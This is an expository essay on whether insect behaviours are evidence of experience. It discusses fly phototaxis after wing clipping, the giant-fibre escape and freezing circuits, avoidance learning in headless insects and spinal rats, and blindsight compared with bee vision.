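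How much wing clipping changes a fly's preference for light depends on the test and the strain. In pilot versions of the maze with a lamp at the end of a tube, clipped flies were less drawn to light but never avoided it. Gorostiza and colleagues chose the final version because it gave scores both above zero (attraction to light) and below zero (avoidance). Even in that version, clipped flies from some normal strains scored above zero. The general finding is therefore that clipping weakens the attraction to light, which turns into avoidance only in some cases.

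### Dopamine and octopamine

Dopamine and octopamine are chemicals that change how neurons respond. Octopamine is roughly the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. The team used genes that act only when warm to block or activate the neurons that release each chemical, and tested the flies in the maze at 32 °C (5 to 7 runs per group).

| Change to the neurons | Flies with intact wings | Flies with clipped wings |
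|---|---|---|
| None | Light | Dark |
| Dopamine neurons blocked | Dark | Dark |
| Octopamine neurons blocked | Light | Light |
| Dopamine neurons activated | Light | Light |
| Octopamine neurons activated | Indifferent | Dark |

Blocking certain neurons made flies with intact wings respond to light as if they had none, and made clipped flies respond as if they could fly. The flies with altered neurons could still fly out of their vials if their wings were intact, so the treatment had not simply stopped them from flying. The result for activated octopamine neurons is the weakest, because one line of control flies also changed its preference with temperature (p = 0.012, against a corrected threshold of 0.013). The method also affects neurons that release tyramine, a close relative of octopamine, and cannot show which of the two chemicals is responsible. The team did not record from these neurons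 to see whether their activity changes when a fly loses the ability to fly.

### Weighing values or changing a setting

The paper's title calls this a decision, and its abstract calls it "value-driven". A 2018 review, *Does Cognition Have a Role in Plasticity of "Innate Behavior"?*, argues that a grounded fly finds the dangers of the light more prominent because escape is harder, and chooses to hide until it can fly again.

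"Decision" can mean much less than this. *Phototactic Decision-Making by Microalgae* (2025) applies the word to single cells swimming under several lights. Neuroscientists also apply it to leech nervous systems that have been removed from the body and respond to the same electrical pulse sometimes with signals for swimming and sometimes with signals for crawling. In a discussion that Brembs recounts, the neuroscientist John Krakauer insisted that decisions happen for reasons, and denied that choosing which foot to start walking with is a decision. The fly's change has a reason in the sense that hiding is useful to a fly that can't fly. But natural selection could have produced the change for that reason, without the fly comparing anything.

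The two-sensor vehicle described earlier needs only one more variable to behave in the same way. Suppose that it has a constant forward speed, to which the light readings add or subtract, so that it turns towards the left at the rate

ω = g(sL − sR)/d

where g is now an adjustable gain. Let F be its ability to fly, from 0 for none to 1 for normal, and set g = k(2F − 1). With the earlier figures (k = 0.1, d = 0.2, sL = 3, sR = 2), the vehicle turns towards the lamp at 0.5 radians per second when F = 1, and away from it at the same rate when F = 0. At F = 0.5 it ignores the lamp, like the flies without wing tips. When F recovers, so does the attraction.

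The model also fits the chemical results if the added term is split into two opposing signals, D = 1 + F for dopamine and O = 2 − F for octopamine. Their difference is still 2F − 1, and the gain is k times this difference, limited to the range from −1 to 1. An intact fly has D = 2 and O = 1, a difference of 1. Blocking dopamine changes the difference to 0 − 1 = −1, the value for a clipped fly. A clipped fly has D = 1 and O = 2, so blocking octopamine changes the difference to 1 − 0 = 1, the value for an intact fly. If activation adds 2 to D or 1 to O, the model matches every entry in the table, including the indifference of intact flies with activated octopamine neurons. These quantities were chosen to fit the results, and others would fit as well, but they show that the results can be explained without assuming that flies compare imagined outcomes.

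The harder part for the fly is assessing its own flying ability. Its preference for light or dark changes with faults in its wings, muscles, halteres or antennae, even though it is walking at the time. Brembs, Colomb and colleagues proposed an "online flight-ability monitor", and the 2016 paper compares the result to metacognition, the assessment of one's own mental abilities. A single monitor that combines all this information would be a modest kind of self-monitoring. But each flight organ could instead have its own connection to the dopamine and octopamine neurons, in which case nothing in the fly would represent its overall flying ability.

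Even the intermediate scores are ambiguous, because a group scores zero both when every fly is indifferent and when half the flies firmly choose light and half firmly choose dark. Repeated tests of individual flies with trimmed wings would show whether trimming shifts each fly's preference partway or reverses it completely in some flies and not in others.

Other results would be harder to explain just by adding a variable for whether the fly can fly. An experimenter could ground flies in a way their ancestors never met, such as with a small weight on the back, and see whether they hide before they have tried to take off. Flies could also learn that in one place they can reach safety by walking through the light. If grounded flies then crossed the light there and hid everywhere else, they would be using flying ability together with knowledge of the place. The experimenter could also offer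 food in the light and vary both the hunger and the danger. Consistent trade-offs would suggest a common scale of value for competing actions, which matters to Klein and Barron's proposal for how an insect brain could support experience. An engineer could still build a vehicle that did all this, but it would need memory and a way of combining several needs.

### Other influences on the preference for light

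Flies can learn to avoid light. *The non-nuclear DifB NF-κB isoform affects courtship, circadian, and locomotor behavior* (2025) describes a test that pairs light with paper soaked in bitter quinine. Untrained flies usually choose the lit arm of a maze, and most trained ones choose the dark arm. Earlier work showed that this learning requires functioning mushroom bodies and fails in *rutabaga* mutants. But clipping the wings still changes the preference of *rutabaga* flies and of flies with silenced mushroom body neurons. The same shift from light to dark therefore has at least two causes in the brain, and an observer could not tell from the choice alone which one produced it.

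Drugs given early in life can also shift the preference. In *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis*, Krams, Kolbjonoks and colleagues (2025) fed larvae substances that act on serotonin, another chemical that adjusts neurons, and later tested about 300 adult males from each group, 40 times each. Untreated flies chose the light in 73% of trials. Flies fed a chemical that the body turns into serotonin chose it in 65%, and those fed escitalopram, an antidepressant, in 52%. A drug that blocks serotonin production had no effect, perhaps because this strain has little serotonin to begin with. The researchers declined to call the escitalopram flies depressed, and rightly, since a fly's response to light need not reflect its mood.

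Revel, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the post-mating responses of Drosophila hydei*, found that mating also alters the light preference of female *D. hydei*, a relative of the usual laboratory fly. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (2026) examines a different conflict by testing when male flies will cross a zone that gives them electric shocks. Hunger influences whether they cross, but at intermediate shock strengths some well-fed flies crossed even with no sign of food. This looks more like several competing motives than one switch, although a controller with a few added terms might still reproduce it.

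Dopamine's involvement is poor evidence that light feels good to a fly that can fly, because activating dopamine neurons does not always attract flies. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* (2025) reports that flies move away when experimenters activate dopamine neurons that serve as a reward signal in learning. In *Flexible Valence Coding by Dopaminergic PPM2 Neurons in Drosophila*, flies at first avoided the activation of another group of dopamine neurons and later mildly approached it. The effects of octopamine also vary across insects. It appears to promote the approach to light in a sap-sucking citrus pest, according to *Octopamine Signaling Regulates Phototactic Behavior via a β-Adrenergic-like Receptor in Diaphorina citri* (2026), and in honeybees its effect depends on how experimenters give it.

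### A flexible response and experience

Gorostiza and colleagues argue that even simple-looking behaviour involves a choice of action. They do not claim that the flies feel anything, but their results are evidence against the view that a fly is a set of fixed reflexes. The idea that the same stimulus always produces the same movement is therefore not a good reason to deny that insects have experience.

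These findings are much weaker as positive evidence of experience. A fly fresh from its pupal case cannot yet fly, and it hides under surfaces until its wings are ready, about seven hours later. Selection would favour this whether or not the young fly felt exposed in the open, since predators eat flies that cannot get away. The same mechanism could also operate in an adult with sticky wings. The behaviour is therefore likely even without experience, and its likelihood ratio is probably only a little above 1. W. Grey Walter's robot tortoise also changed its response to a bright lamp when its battery ran low.

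Walking towards light would give absurd results as a benchmark for experience. The same fly would pass, fail with sugar on its wings and pass again after a wash, but nobody thinks the sugar changes its capacity for experience. A strong response to light also doesn't seem to go with other abilities that people have proposed as signs of experience. In *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* (2026), how strongly bees responded to light did not significantly predict how well they learned visual tasks, though with 24 bees the study could have missed a moderate link.

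## Flies escaping an approaching object

A fruit fly with sticky wings has time to find a dark place and hide, but a fly facing a predator's strike or a hand coming down has only a fraction of a second to escape. The fly sees the approaching object's image expand, a pattern called a looming stimulus. Biologists can produce the same pattern with a dark disc that grows on a screen. This has let them test thousands of flies, record from single neurons during an escape, and switch those neurons off to see what changes.

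### How the image grows

Suppose that an object travels straight towards the eye at a constant speed v. Let l be half its width and t the time left before contact, so that its distance is vt. Half of the object fills an angle whose tangent is l/vt, and the whole of it fills twice that angle:

θ = 2 arctan(l / vt)

Size and speed matter only through the ratio l/v, which is a length of time. A hand 10 centimetres wide has a half-width of 0.05 metres, so if it comes down at 2.5 metres per second, its ratio is 0.05/2.5 = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds. A beetle 1 centimetre wide flying at 25 centimetres per second has the same ratio, so it fills the same angle as the hand at any given time before contact.

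The image grows slowly at first and then very fast. The hand fills 11 degrees of the fly's view 200 milliseconds before contact, 23 degrees at 100 milliseconds, 44 degrees at 50 and 90 degrees at 20. If the fly reacted when the image reached 60 degrees, the time remaining would be

t = (l/v) / tan(θ/2) = 20 / tan 30° = 20/0.577 ≈ 35 milliseconds

If the hand came down twice as fast, the fly would have only about 17 milliseconds to escape. An animal that waits for the image to reach a fixed size therefore gets less warning of a faster attacker, unless it also responds to how quickly the image expands.

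### From eye to leg

In fruit flies, signals from the light-sensitive cells pass through the layers of the optic lobe to two types of neuron that project into the central brain. LC4 neurons signal how fast the image of an approaching object is expanding, and LPLC2 neurons signal how large it is. Both types connect to the giant fibres, a pair of unusually thick neurons, one on each side, that run from the brain through the neck to the ventral nerve cord. According to *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging* (2025), LC4 and LPLC2 neurons make 98.5% of the synapses, or junctions, that the giant fibres receive directly from the optic lobe.

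Ache, Polsky and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Basis for Looming Size and Velocity Encoding*, recorded from the giant fibre after silencing the LPLC2 neurons. The part of its response that depended on size disappeared, and the part that depended on speed remained. They could reproduce the normal response by adding the two parts together:

response = a × (rate of expansion) + b × exp[−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²]

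Here a, b, θ₀ and σ are constants, and the last term is a bell-shaped curve that peaks when the image reaches size θ₀. A model of this form also predicted when the response would peak.

If the response is strong enough, the giant fibre fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that neurons use as a signal. One spike is enough to make the fly jump. It travels down the fibre in about 0.3 milliseconds. In the nerve cord, it excites the motor neuron of the jump muscle, which straightens the middle legs, and a second neuron that activates the muscles that pull the wings down.

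### A fast take-off and a steady one

Von Reyn, Breads and colleagues (2014), in *A spike-timing mechanism for action selection*, were the first to show that the giant fibre, long suspected of triggering escape, responds to the sight of a predator. They also found that it produces only one of two kinds of take-off. In the long kind, the fly raises its wings fully before it jumps, then flies off steadily. In the short kind, it jumps without fully raising them. According to HHMI, where the team worked, they analysed more than 4,000 flies and found the short take-off to be 8 milliseconds faster on average, though it often left the fly tumbling through the air.

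When the team silenced the giant fibres, short take-offs disappeared, but the flies still escaped with long ones. When the team activated the giant fibres with no disc on the screen, the flies made short take-offs. Recordings showed that the giant fibre also fires during some long take-offs, and that the type of take-off depends on when it fires. As the image grows, other neurons with a lower threshold begin to raise the wings. If the giant fibre fires soon afterwards, it interrupts this sequence and the fly jumps at once. If it fires late or not at all, the fly completes the long take-off.

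The looming formula shows why a faster approach favours the short take-off. *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation* (Chai, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the giant fibre's threshold at about 40 degrees. Suppose the neurons that raise the wings respond at 35 degrees. In a slow approach, with l/v = 40 milliseconds, the image reaches 35 degrees 127 milliseconds before contact and 40 degrees 110 milliseconds before contact, so the wing-raising neurons respond 17 milliseconds before the giant fibre. In a fast approach, with l/v = 10 milliseconds, the gap is only about 4 milliseconds. Short take-offs last less than 7 milliseconds and long ones last more, so the giant fibre's spike would often come too late to interrupt the wing-raising in the slow approach but not in the fast one. The real thresholds must vary or lie closer together,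 because short take-offs were more common in Chai's tests even at the slower speed.

Chai and colleagues also tested whether the giant fibre keeps flies alive. They put 100 flies with silenced giant fibres and 100 with working ones in a box with ten wild-caught damselflies, slender relatives of dragonflies. After eight hours, the damselflies had eaten significantly more of the flies with silenced fibres. In separate films of 31 attacks, flies with silenced fibres escaped about half as often as the others. A damselfly's head fills 40 degrees of the fly's view from about 3 millimetres away. At the average peak attack speed of 0.167 metres per second, the damselfly covers that distance in 18 milliseconds, so saving 8 milliseconds could easily decide whether the fly escapes.

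Flies with silenced giant fibres began to raise their wings at about the usual time, but in fast approaches their feet left the ground later. The giant fibre's thickness, which makes it conduct quickly, therefore seems to help its signal overtake those of the slower pathways rather than start the escape earlier. Silenced flies were also less likely to take off at all in these tests, although according to HHMI's account of the 2014 work, silencing had no obvious effect on whether flies escaped.

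### Aiming the jump

A spike in the giant fibre straightens both middle legs together, so it can make a fly jump but cannot set the direction. Yet flies jump away from a threat. Card and Dickinson (2008), in *Visually Mediated Motor Planning in the Escape Response of Drosophila*, dropped a black disc 14 centimetres across towards flies on a small platform and filmed them at 5,400 frames per second. The disc made 96% of the flies take off, on average 215 milliseconds after it began to fall. They jumped backwards when it came from the front and forwards when it came from behind. When it came from the side, they jumped roughly halfway between directly away and straight ahead. A clear windshield made no significant difference, so the sight of the disc was enough to trigger the escape.

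About 200 milliseconds before take-off, the flies began to aim their jump by stepping and leaning, which moved their centre of mass relative to their middle legs. If the centre of mass lies behind the middle feet, straightening those legs pushes the fly backwards. Flies without wings jumped in much the same directions as intact ones. Flies without middle legs could not jump, but they leaned away from the disc and their wings lifted them off in that direction.

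Card and Dickinson found that a fly's leg movements depended on how it was already standing as well as on the direction of the threat. A very simple reflex would produce one fixed movement for each direction. When the disc came from the front, flies with their weight ahead of their middle feet moved those feet a long way forwards, while flies with their weight already behind their middle feet moved them slightly backwards. In both cases the centre of mass moved towards roughly the same place relative to the feet. Eleven of the 147 flies moved their legs, wings or both but never jumped, so these preparatory movements do not commit a fly to taking off.

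Card and Dickinson call this motor planning, an ability that neuroscientists often associate with the vertebrate cortex. But the fly may need only a simple mechanism. A controller that shifts the centre of mass by the difference between its current position and a target position would also produce large corrections from bad postures and small ones from good postures. Card and Dickinson acknowledge that the brain might send the same command every time, and that position sensors in the legs and circuits in the nerve cord might then adjust it.

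Later work has identified a likely route for the directional signal. According to *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action* (2023), LC4 neurons overlap with nine descending neurons besides the giant fibre. The number of synapses an LC4 neuron makes on each of these nine can depend on the part of the visual field it covers, so the position of a threat can determine which way the fly shifts its weight without the fly needing a separate map of its surroundings.

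### Freezing instead of fleeing

Flies sometimes freeze instead of fleeing. In *Speed dependent descending control of freezing behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, Zacarias, Namiki and colleagues (2018) showed single flies in a covered arena 3 centimetres wide 20 looming discs over five minutes. The 300 flies jumped at 6.4% of the discs. By the end, 70% of them were completely still, some with legs held off the ground, compared with 12% of a control group that saw random dots darken the screen by a similar amount. In another group of 100 flies, half froze for more than a minute after five discs.

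When the researchers let flies climb through a hole in the lid and showed them a disc there, 36 of 40 jumped. Most of the flies under the lid did not take off, but they still responded. The frozen ones twitched each time a new disc appeared, and most of those that did not freeze ran, usually away from the screen. A test of awareness based on take-off would therefore pass most of the flies that climbed out and fail most of those under the lid, even though both groups responded.

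A fly's walking speed had a large effect on whether it froze or fled. When the researchers showed the disc only to slow-moving flies, 77% froze, compared with 27% when they showed it only to fast-moving ones. Fleeing flies often paused briefly before they ran, and their speed did not significantly change how often they paused. This suggests that fast flies did not freeze less often simply because they found it harder to stop.

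Zacarias and colleagues traced the freezing to a pair of descending neurons called DNp09. When they silenced these neurons, only 20% of flies froze, compared with 55% and 63% in two control groups. These flies still ran from the disc, and they jumped more often than the controls. When the researchers activated DNp09 with red light and showed no disc, flies froze in 62% of trials, usually after a short run. Flies moving slowly still froze more often (85%) than flies moving very fast (55%). Because the light bypassed the visual detection of a threat, walking speed must affect a step between detecting the threat and moving the legs.

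### Recent maps of the circuit

Recent connectomes (maps of neurons and their connections) of the fly's nerve cord show that the giant fibre is less isolated than older diagrams suggested. Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, found 97 neurons that connect to it within the nerve cord, downstream of the brain. *A library of lineage-specific driver lines connects developing neuronal circuits to behavior* (2025) describes a family of neurons that receive signals from the giant fibre and supply a quarter of its input. These neurons also receive information about the position of the legs.

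Ceballos and colleagues tested a group of eight neurons from this family. They stimulated the giant fibre electrically, just strongly enough to produce a muscle response about 20% of the time. When they also activated the eight neurons with light, the same stimulation produced a response nearly every time. The experiment used only five flies, and its genetic method also labelled a few related neurons, but the effect was large. They conclude that the giant fibre is at the centre of a distributed control system and is not part of a simple reflex arc.

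Other connections may block an escape. Cheong, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, found neurons that connect to the far end of the giant fibre and probably inhibit it. Some descending neurons connect to these inhibitors. Others connect to cells that probably inhibit the inhibitors, which would let the giant fibre's spike through. A fly might therefore see the same disc and produce the same spike in its brain twice, but jump only once. This is a prediction from the wiring, and nobody has yet shown when a fly uses these connections.

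The maps show nothing that looks like fear. Most of the newly described neurons are in the nerve cord, and many could simply detect whether the legs are in a good position to jump. They make the escape more complex than a single reflex, but such complexity is common in systems that control movement.

### Whether fear has anything left to explain

Sceptics about insect experience can make a strong case from these findings. Researchers know which neurons detect the disc, how the giant fibre combines their signals and how its spike reaches the muscles. They can remove the short take-off by silencing two neurons and produce it by activating them, even when there is no threat. Adding fear to this account would not improve any of its predictions. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (2012) describes the traditional view that giant-fibre escapes gain their speed by giving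 up flexibility, and that any variation in them is noise. On that view, an experience could have little influence on the escape.

Human reactions support the sceptics too. A sudden bang makes a person's eyelids begin to close within about a twentieth of a second, and drivers often find that they braked before they felt afraid. *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses to an approaching threat* (2026) describes human defensive behaviour as automatic, with people typically freezing at first and fleeing once the threat is close. Since people can feel fear but sometimes protect themselves before they feel it, a fly's fast escape is poor evidence that it feels fear.

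These arguments weaken the take-off as evidence of experience, but they do not show that the fly feels nothing. If a complete account of a circuit ruled out experience, a complete account of the human brain would show that people feel no fear. The fly's circuit makes the take-off highly probable whether or not the fly has experiences, so the take-off's likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

People who are startled often feel afraid a moment later. William James argued in 1884 that fear is the feeling of bodily reactions that have already begun, so a person feels afraid because of trembling or running. Whether or not he was right, a fast route to the muscles can exist alongside a slower process that a person feels. Flies have some wiring of this general kind for harmful stimuli. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (2025) links signals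 from the same kind of sensory neuron to both a quick escape and longer-lasting avoidance. A slower state is therefore possible in flies, but better evidence for one would be wariness that outlasts the threat and changes how the fly responds to other things.

The human delays may not apply to flies, because signals travel a much shorter distance in a brain smaller than a pinhead. But if experience influences a fly's escape, it has more time to do so during the 200 milliseconds of stepping and leaning, or during minutes of freezing, than in the last few milliseconds before a short take-off.

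People who think insects have experiences can also point to the choice between freezing and fleeing, which a single path from eye to leg could not produce. Other animals make similar choices. *Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae* (2025) cites the example of hungry crayfish, which freeze at a looming stimulus instead of flipping their tails to escape. *Hoverfly responses to looming stimuli depend on elevation and speed* (2026) cites the example of crabs, which run to their burrow if it is near and freeze if it is far away. It also notes that a flying fruit fly may respond to a looming disc by stretching out its legs, apparently to land, although the same disc would make a perching fly take off.

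The fly's choice needs at least two routes to the muscles and some way of favouring one of them, but the mechanism could be very simple. When an object approaches, a wheeled robot could compare its own speed with one stored number, then stop if it was moving slowly or drive away if it was moving fast. A little randomness would make its response vary, as the flies' does. The crab's choice is harder to reproduce because the crab must combine the sight of the threat with information about how far away its burrow is. Even so, a robot with a record of that distance could follow the same kind of rule. The choice is good evidence against a single fixed reflex, but its likelihood ratio for experience is probably still close to 1.

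## Headless cockroaches and people with blindsight

An insect can apparently learn to avoid an electric shock after it has lost its head. This casts doubt on the idea that learned avoidance is better evidence of experience than a reaction that doesn't have to be learned, such as a fly's jump away from an approaching disc. Learned avoidance can seem like better evidence because the animal is acting on what happened to it earlier, and people who do this often remember how much it hurt.

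### Learning without a brain

Cockroaches and locusts can live for some time without a head because they breathe through holes along their bodies. The ventral nerve cord still controls their legs. Horridge (1962), in *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, suspended headless insects of both kinds and gave one leg repeated shocks whenever the foot dropped below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insects held the leg up for longer and received fewer shocks.

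Shocks alone might make an insect raise its legs, so Horridge wired a second headless insect in series with each one he trained. This second insect, called a yoked control, received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever the position of its own leg. After 40 to 45 minutes, he rewired the pairs so that each insect received shocks only when its own leg dropped. The trained insects then received fewer shocks than the yoked ones, especially at the start. The results were similar when he trained one leg and tested a leg on a different body segment.

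In a letter published the same year, *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, Horridge suggested why a ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that serves one body segment, might have this ability. Detailed information about a leg's position may never reach the brain. If so, only the local ganglion could make lasting adjustments to the leg's posture.

The psychologists Russell Church and Neil Lerner objected in 1976 that the yoked design could produce a difference without any learning. Two mechanical legs that sink at slightly irregular speeds and jerk upwards when shocked would show such a difference. The shock lifts the first leg as soon as it sinks, but the yoked leg stays down until the first leg next sinks. The first leg will therefore spend less time down, although neither leg has learned anything.

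Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, repeated the experiment with one leg hanging over salt water and one shock a second for as long as it touched the surface. Over the first 15 minutes, trained cockroaches kept the leg in the water an average of 7 seconds per minute and yoked ones about 42. When Willner raised the water by 3 millimetres, the figures were 25 and 37 seconds, so this small change had a large effect.

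Willner then looked for memory in 240 cockroaches, half of them yoked. Those retrained within half an hour did better than they had the first time, but their legs had sunk only slowly after the first session, and leg height at the start of retraining was enough to explain the improvement. Cockroaches trained to lower a leg instead of lifting it showed no benefit from that training 15 minutes later. He also trained some to lower the leg and then to lift it. They received an average of 128 shocks in the second task if it began at once and 68 if it began after a 15-minute break, so the earlier training interfered only briefly. He concluded that a headless cockroach does not remember the correct response for as long as 15 minutes, and he left open whether it learns at all.

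The evidence from rats is stronger. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, describe a version of Horridge's procedure for rats whose spinal cords surgeons have cut, so that the hind legs have no connection with the brain. To meet Church and Lerner's objection, the team measured how long the rat held its leg up each time it lifted it. For minute i, with the leg in the solution for Tᵢ seconds and nᵢ lifts, the average is:

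duration = (60 − Tᵢ) / (nᵢ + 1)

If a leg spends 15 seconds of a minute in the solution and lifts eight times, it stays up for an average of 45/9 = 5 seconds. If it later spends 6 seconds in the solution and lifts twice, the average is 54/3 = 18 seconds. Church and Lerner's mechanical leg would not stay up for longer as training went on. The trained rats did hold their legs up for longer, but the yoked rats did not. Delaying the start of the shock by a tenth of a second eliminated the effect. When the team tested all the rats under the same conditions, the trained ones also relearned faster than rats that had never been shocked.

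In mice the effect lasts at least a day. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, an account of experiments published in *Science* in 2024, reports that the hind legs settled into the safe position faster on the second day than on the first. Silencing one class of spinal neurons on the second day removed the benefit of training, and exciting them made the legs settle 80% faster.

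Some of the memory may lie outside the spinal cord, at the junction between nerve and muscle. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that rats that had learned to hold a leg up kept doing so after experimenters removed the part of the cord responsible for the learning. A drug that blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle made the leg sink. Training had apparently strengthened the junction, and nobody proposes that a rat feels anything there.

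### Learned helplessness

Dogs given repeated shocks they cannot escape may later sit still through shocks they could easily avoid, which psychologists call learned helplessness. As Baratta, Seligman and Maier recount in *From helplessness to controllability*, the original explanation was that the animal learns that its actions make no difference. Helplessness is also a major symptom of human depression, so a similar response in an animal might seem like evidence that it feels bad.

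Something like learned helplessness occurs without a brain. *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites a 1997 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues about a cockroach leg attached only to its own ganglion. The ganglion took much longer to learn to keep the leg up if it had first received shocks that did not depend on the leg's position. In Grau's rats with severed spinal cords, six minutes of such shocks, about 180 of them, prevented learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the tail or the other leg had the same effect. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's opioids, temporarily restored the ability to learn, as it does in intact rats.

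"Giving up" is a poor description of this, because the yoked rats lifted their legs more often than any others in the retest but failed to hold them up for longer. Willner's yoked cockroaches also learned poorly, for up to an hour, and he thought they had probably just become used to the shocks. Like Seligman and Maier's dogs, these animals later had difficulty learning, but they did not show the passivity that makes the dogs look depressed.

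If a severed cord has no experience, these results raise the probability that an animal without experience would learn to avoid a shock. Suppose someone had put that probability at 0.3, and the probability for an animal with experience at 0.9. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and evidence of such learning would raise a prior of 0.20 that the animal has experience to 0.43. After reading about the rats, they might replace the 0.3 with 0.8. The ratio would then be about 1.1, and the same evidence would raise the prior only to 0.22. The same reasoning applies to slow learning after uncontrollable shocks.

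In a 2012 review, Grau assumes that these rats feel no pain from the shocks, because the fibres that would carry the signals to the brain are cut. That is a good reason to think the rat's brain feels nothing, but it does not strictly rule out some experience in the spinal cord. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, does not rule it out either, but he thinks it would be credulous to infer experience from avoidance learning alone, since a nematode worm with 302 neurons can also learn to avoid things.

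Intact insects remember for much longer than headless ones. Willner cites experiments in which intact insects retained a conditioned response for up to eight days, and cockroaches remembered a maze for weeks. Grau's team also found that the spinal cord can learn only responses close to its existing reflexes. Willner's cockroaches seem to be an exception, since they learned both to lift a leg and to lower it. But they were better at learning to lower it when the shocks were longer, and the shocks themselves pushed the leg down. Bees can learn much more arbitrary rules. Rethink Priorities describes honeybees that learned to expect sugar with one odour when they saw one colour and with a different odour when they saw another. It rates this kind of learning as better evidence than simple conditioning.

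Still, the spinal cord has repeatedly done more than researchers expected. In Grau's experiments, 900 shocks at irregular intervals prevented later learning, but 900 at regular intervals did not. The cord distinguished the two patterns even when the experimenters left out half of the regular shocks at random. Some abilities that now seem to require a whole brain may not require one.

### Seeing without reporting it

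Doctors and psychologists can ask a patient what they see and compare the answer with what the patient does. Signals from the eye mostly reach the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Damage to V1 leaves people unable to see in the corresponding part of their field of view. Yet when experimenters insist that they guess, some of them can point to a light they say they cannot see, tell which way something is moving, or distinguish colours. Some can also avoid obstacles. This is called blindsight. Other routes from the eye survive the damage, including one to the superior colliculus in the midbrain.

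GY, one of the most studied patients, lost most of his left V1 in a road accident as a child, and with it most of the right half of his view. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) had him judge whether a stimulus had appeared in the blind area and then bet either a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, but he placed the large bet on only 48% of his correct answers. Since he won or lost the amount he bet, his average gain at that accuracy was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the stake. He would have earned most by betting the large sum every time, so he seems not to have known how well he was doing.

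The remaining vision is limited. Patients cannot tell apart Efron figures, rectangles that differ in the ratio of length to width. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026) write in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* that people with blindsight are also generally poor at recognising things when viewing conditions change, combining sight with another sense, and applying what they can do in one situation to another.

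Monkeys with damage to V1 can also locate lights in the affected part of their visual field. But when experimenters let them signal that there was no light, they did so for the same lights they could locate. This makes it harder to dismiss blindsight as a peculiarity of how people talk about what they see.

### Blindness or caution

In *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients with blindsight do see consciously, but so faintly and strangely that they hesitate to call it seeing. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people detect faint stimuli, shows how this caution about reporting could produce the usual results.

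Suppose that the internal evidence for a light varies from trial to trial around an average of 0 without a light and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A cautious person reports a light only when the evidence exceeds 2.5. That happens on 6.7% of trials with a light and 0.6% of trials without. The person therefore says "nothing there" on 93% of the trials with a light. Now the experimenter shows a light in one of two intervals and asks which. The person picks the interval with more evidence. The difference in evidence averages 1 in favour of the right answer and has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of choosing correctly is:

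P(correct) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the same faint signal, a person almost always denies seeing anything in one task and is right 76% of the time in the other. Explaining this doesn't require a separate, unconscious kind of vision.

*Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1997) reports a test that bears on this explanation. Sensitivity, the distance between the two averages, can be calculated from either task. In the example, it is 1 for both tasks, however cautious the person is. GY's sensitivity was higher when he chose between intervals than when he answered yes or no. In people with normal sight who were shown faint stimuli, the two figures matched. Phillips replies that GY's standard for saying "yes" may shift from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is.

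Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?*, accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. They argue that caution cannot explain all the main findings together, because the patients' awareness is much weaker than their accuracy would suggest. Persaud and colleagues made stimuli in GY's good field hard enough that he did equally well on both sides, and he still reported awareness much more often on the good side. Phillips can say that GY is more cautious about his blind side, but that difference would also need explaining.

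Michel and Lau's weaker claim seems well supported, and it is enough to show that accurate responses to light do not reveal how much someone is aware of. The claim that patients have no visual experience at all is less secure. If Phillips is right, blindsight is not an example of vision without experience, but that would not make insect experience any more likely.

### What bees can do and blindsight patients cannot

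Perhaps all insect vision is like blindsight, and a fly might respond to an approaching disc much as a patient points to a light without being aware of seeing it. Tamietto and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but point out that bees do well at many tasks that people and monkeys with blindsight find difficult. Bees learn complex patterns, group their elements differently depending on the context, and use relations between shapes rather than the shapes themselves. Bumblebees that have learned to tell two objects apart by touch in the dark can also tell them apart by sight alone.

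The comparison is incomplete because the table includes results marked "predicted", which Tamietto and colleagues expected but nobody had tested when they wrote.

| Task | People or monkeys with blindsight | Bees |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a number of items whatever their colour, shape or arrangement | Predicted to fail | Succeed |
| Telling Efron figures apart | People fail | Predicted to succeed |
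| Combining vision with another sense | Generally poor | Succeed with vision and touch |

The paper illustrates two cases, the number task and the Efron figures, and each has results from only one group. Experimenters would need to give both groups comparable tasks to measure the size of the difference.

Even a large difference might not be due to experience. The same paper cites models of insect vision with very few components that can generalise between images and recognise an object wherever it appears. If those models have no experience, these tasks do not require it. Tamietto and colleagues conclude only that we should not assume that a small nervous system lacks visual awareness, and the evidence supports that.

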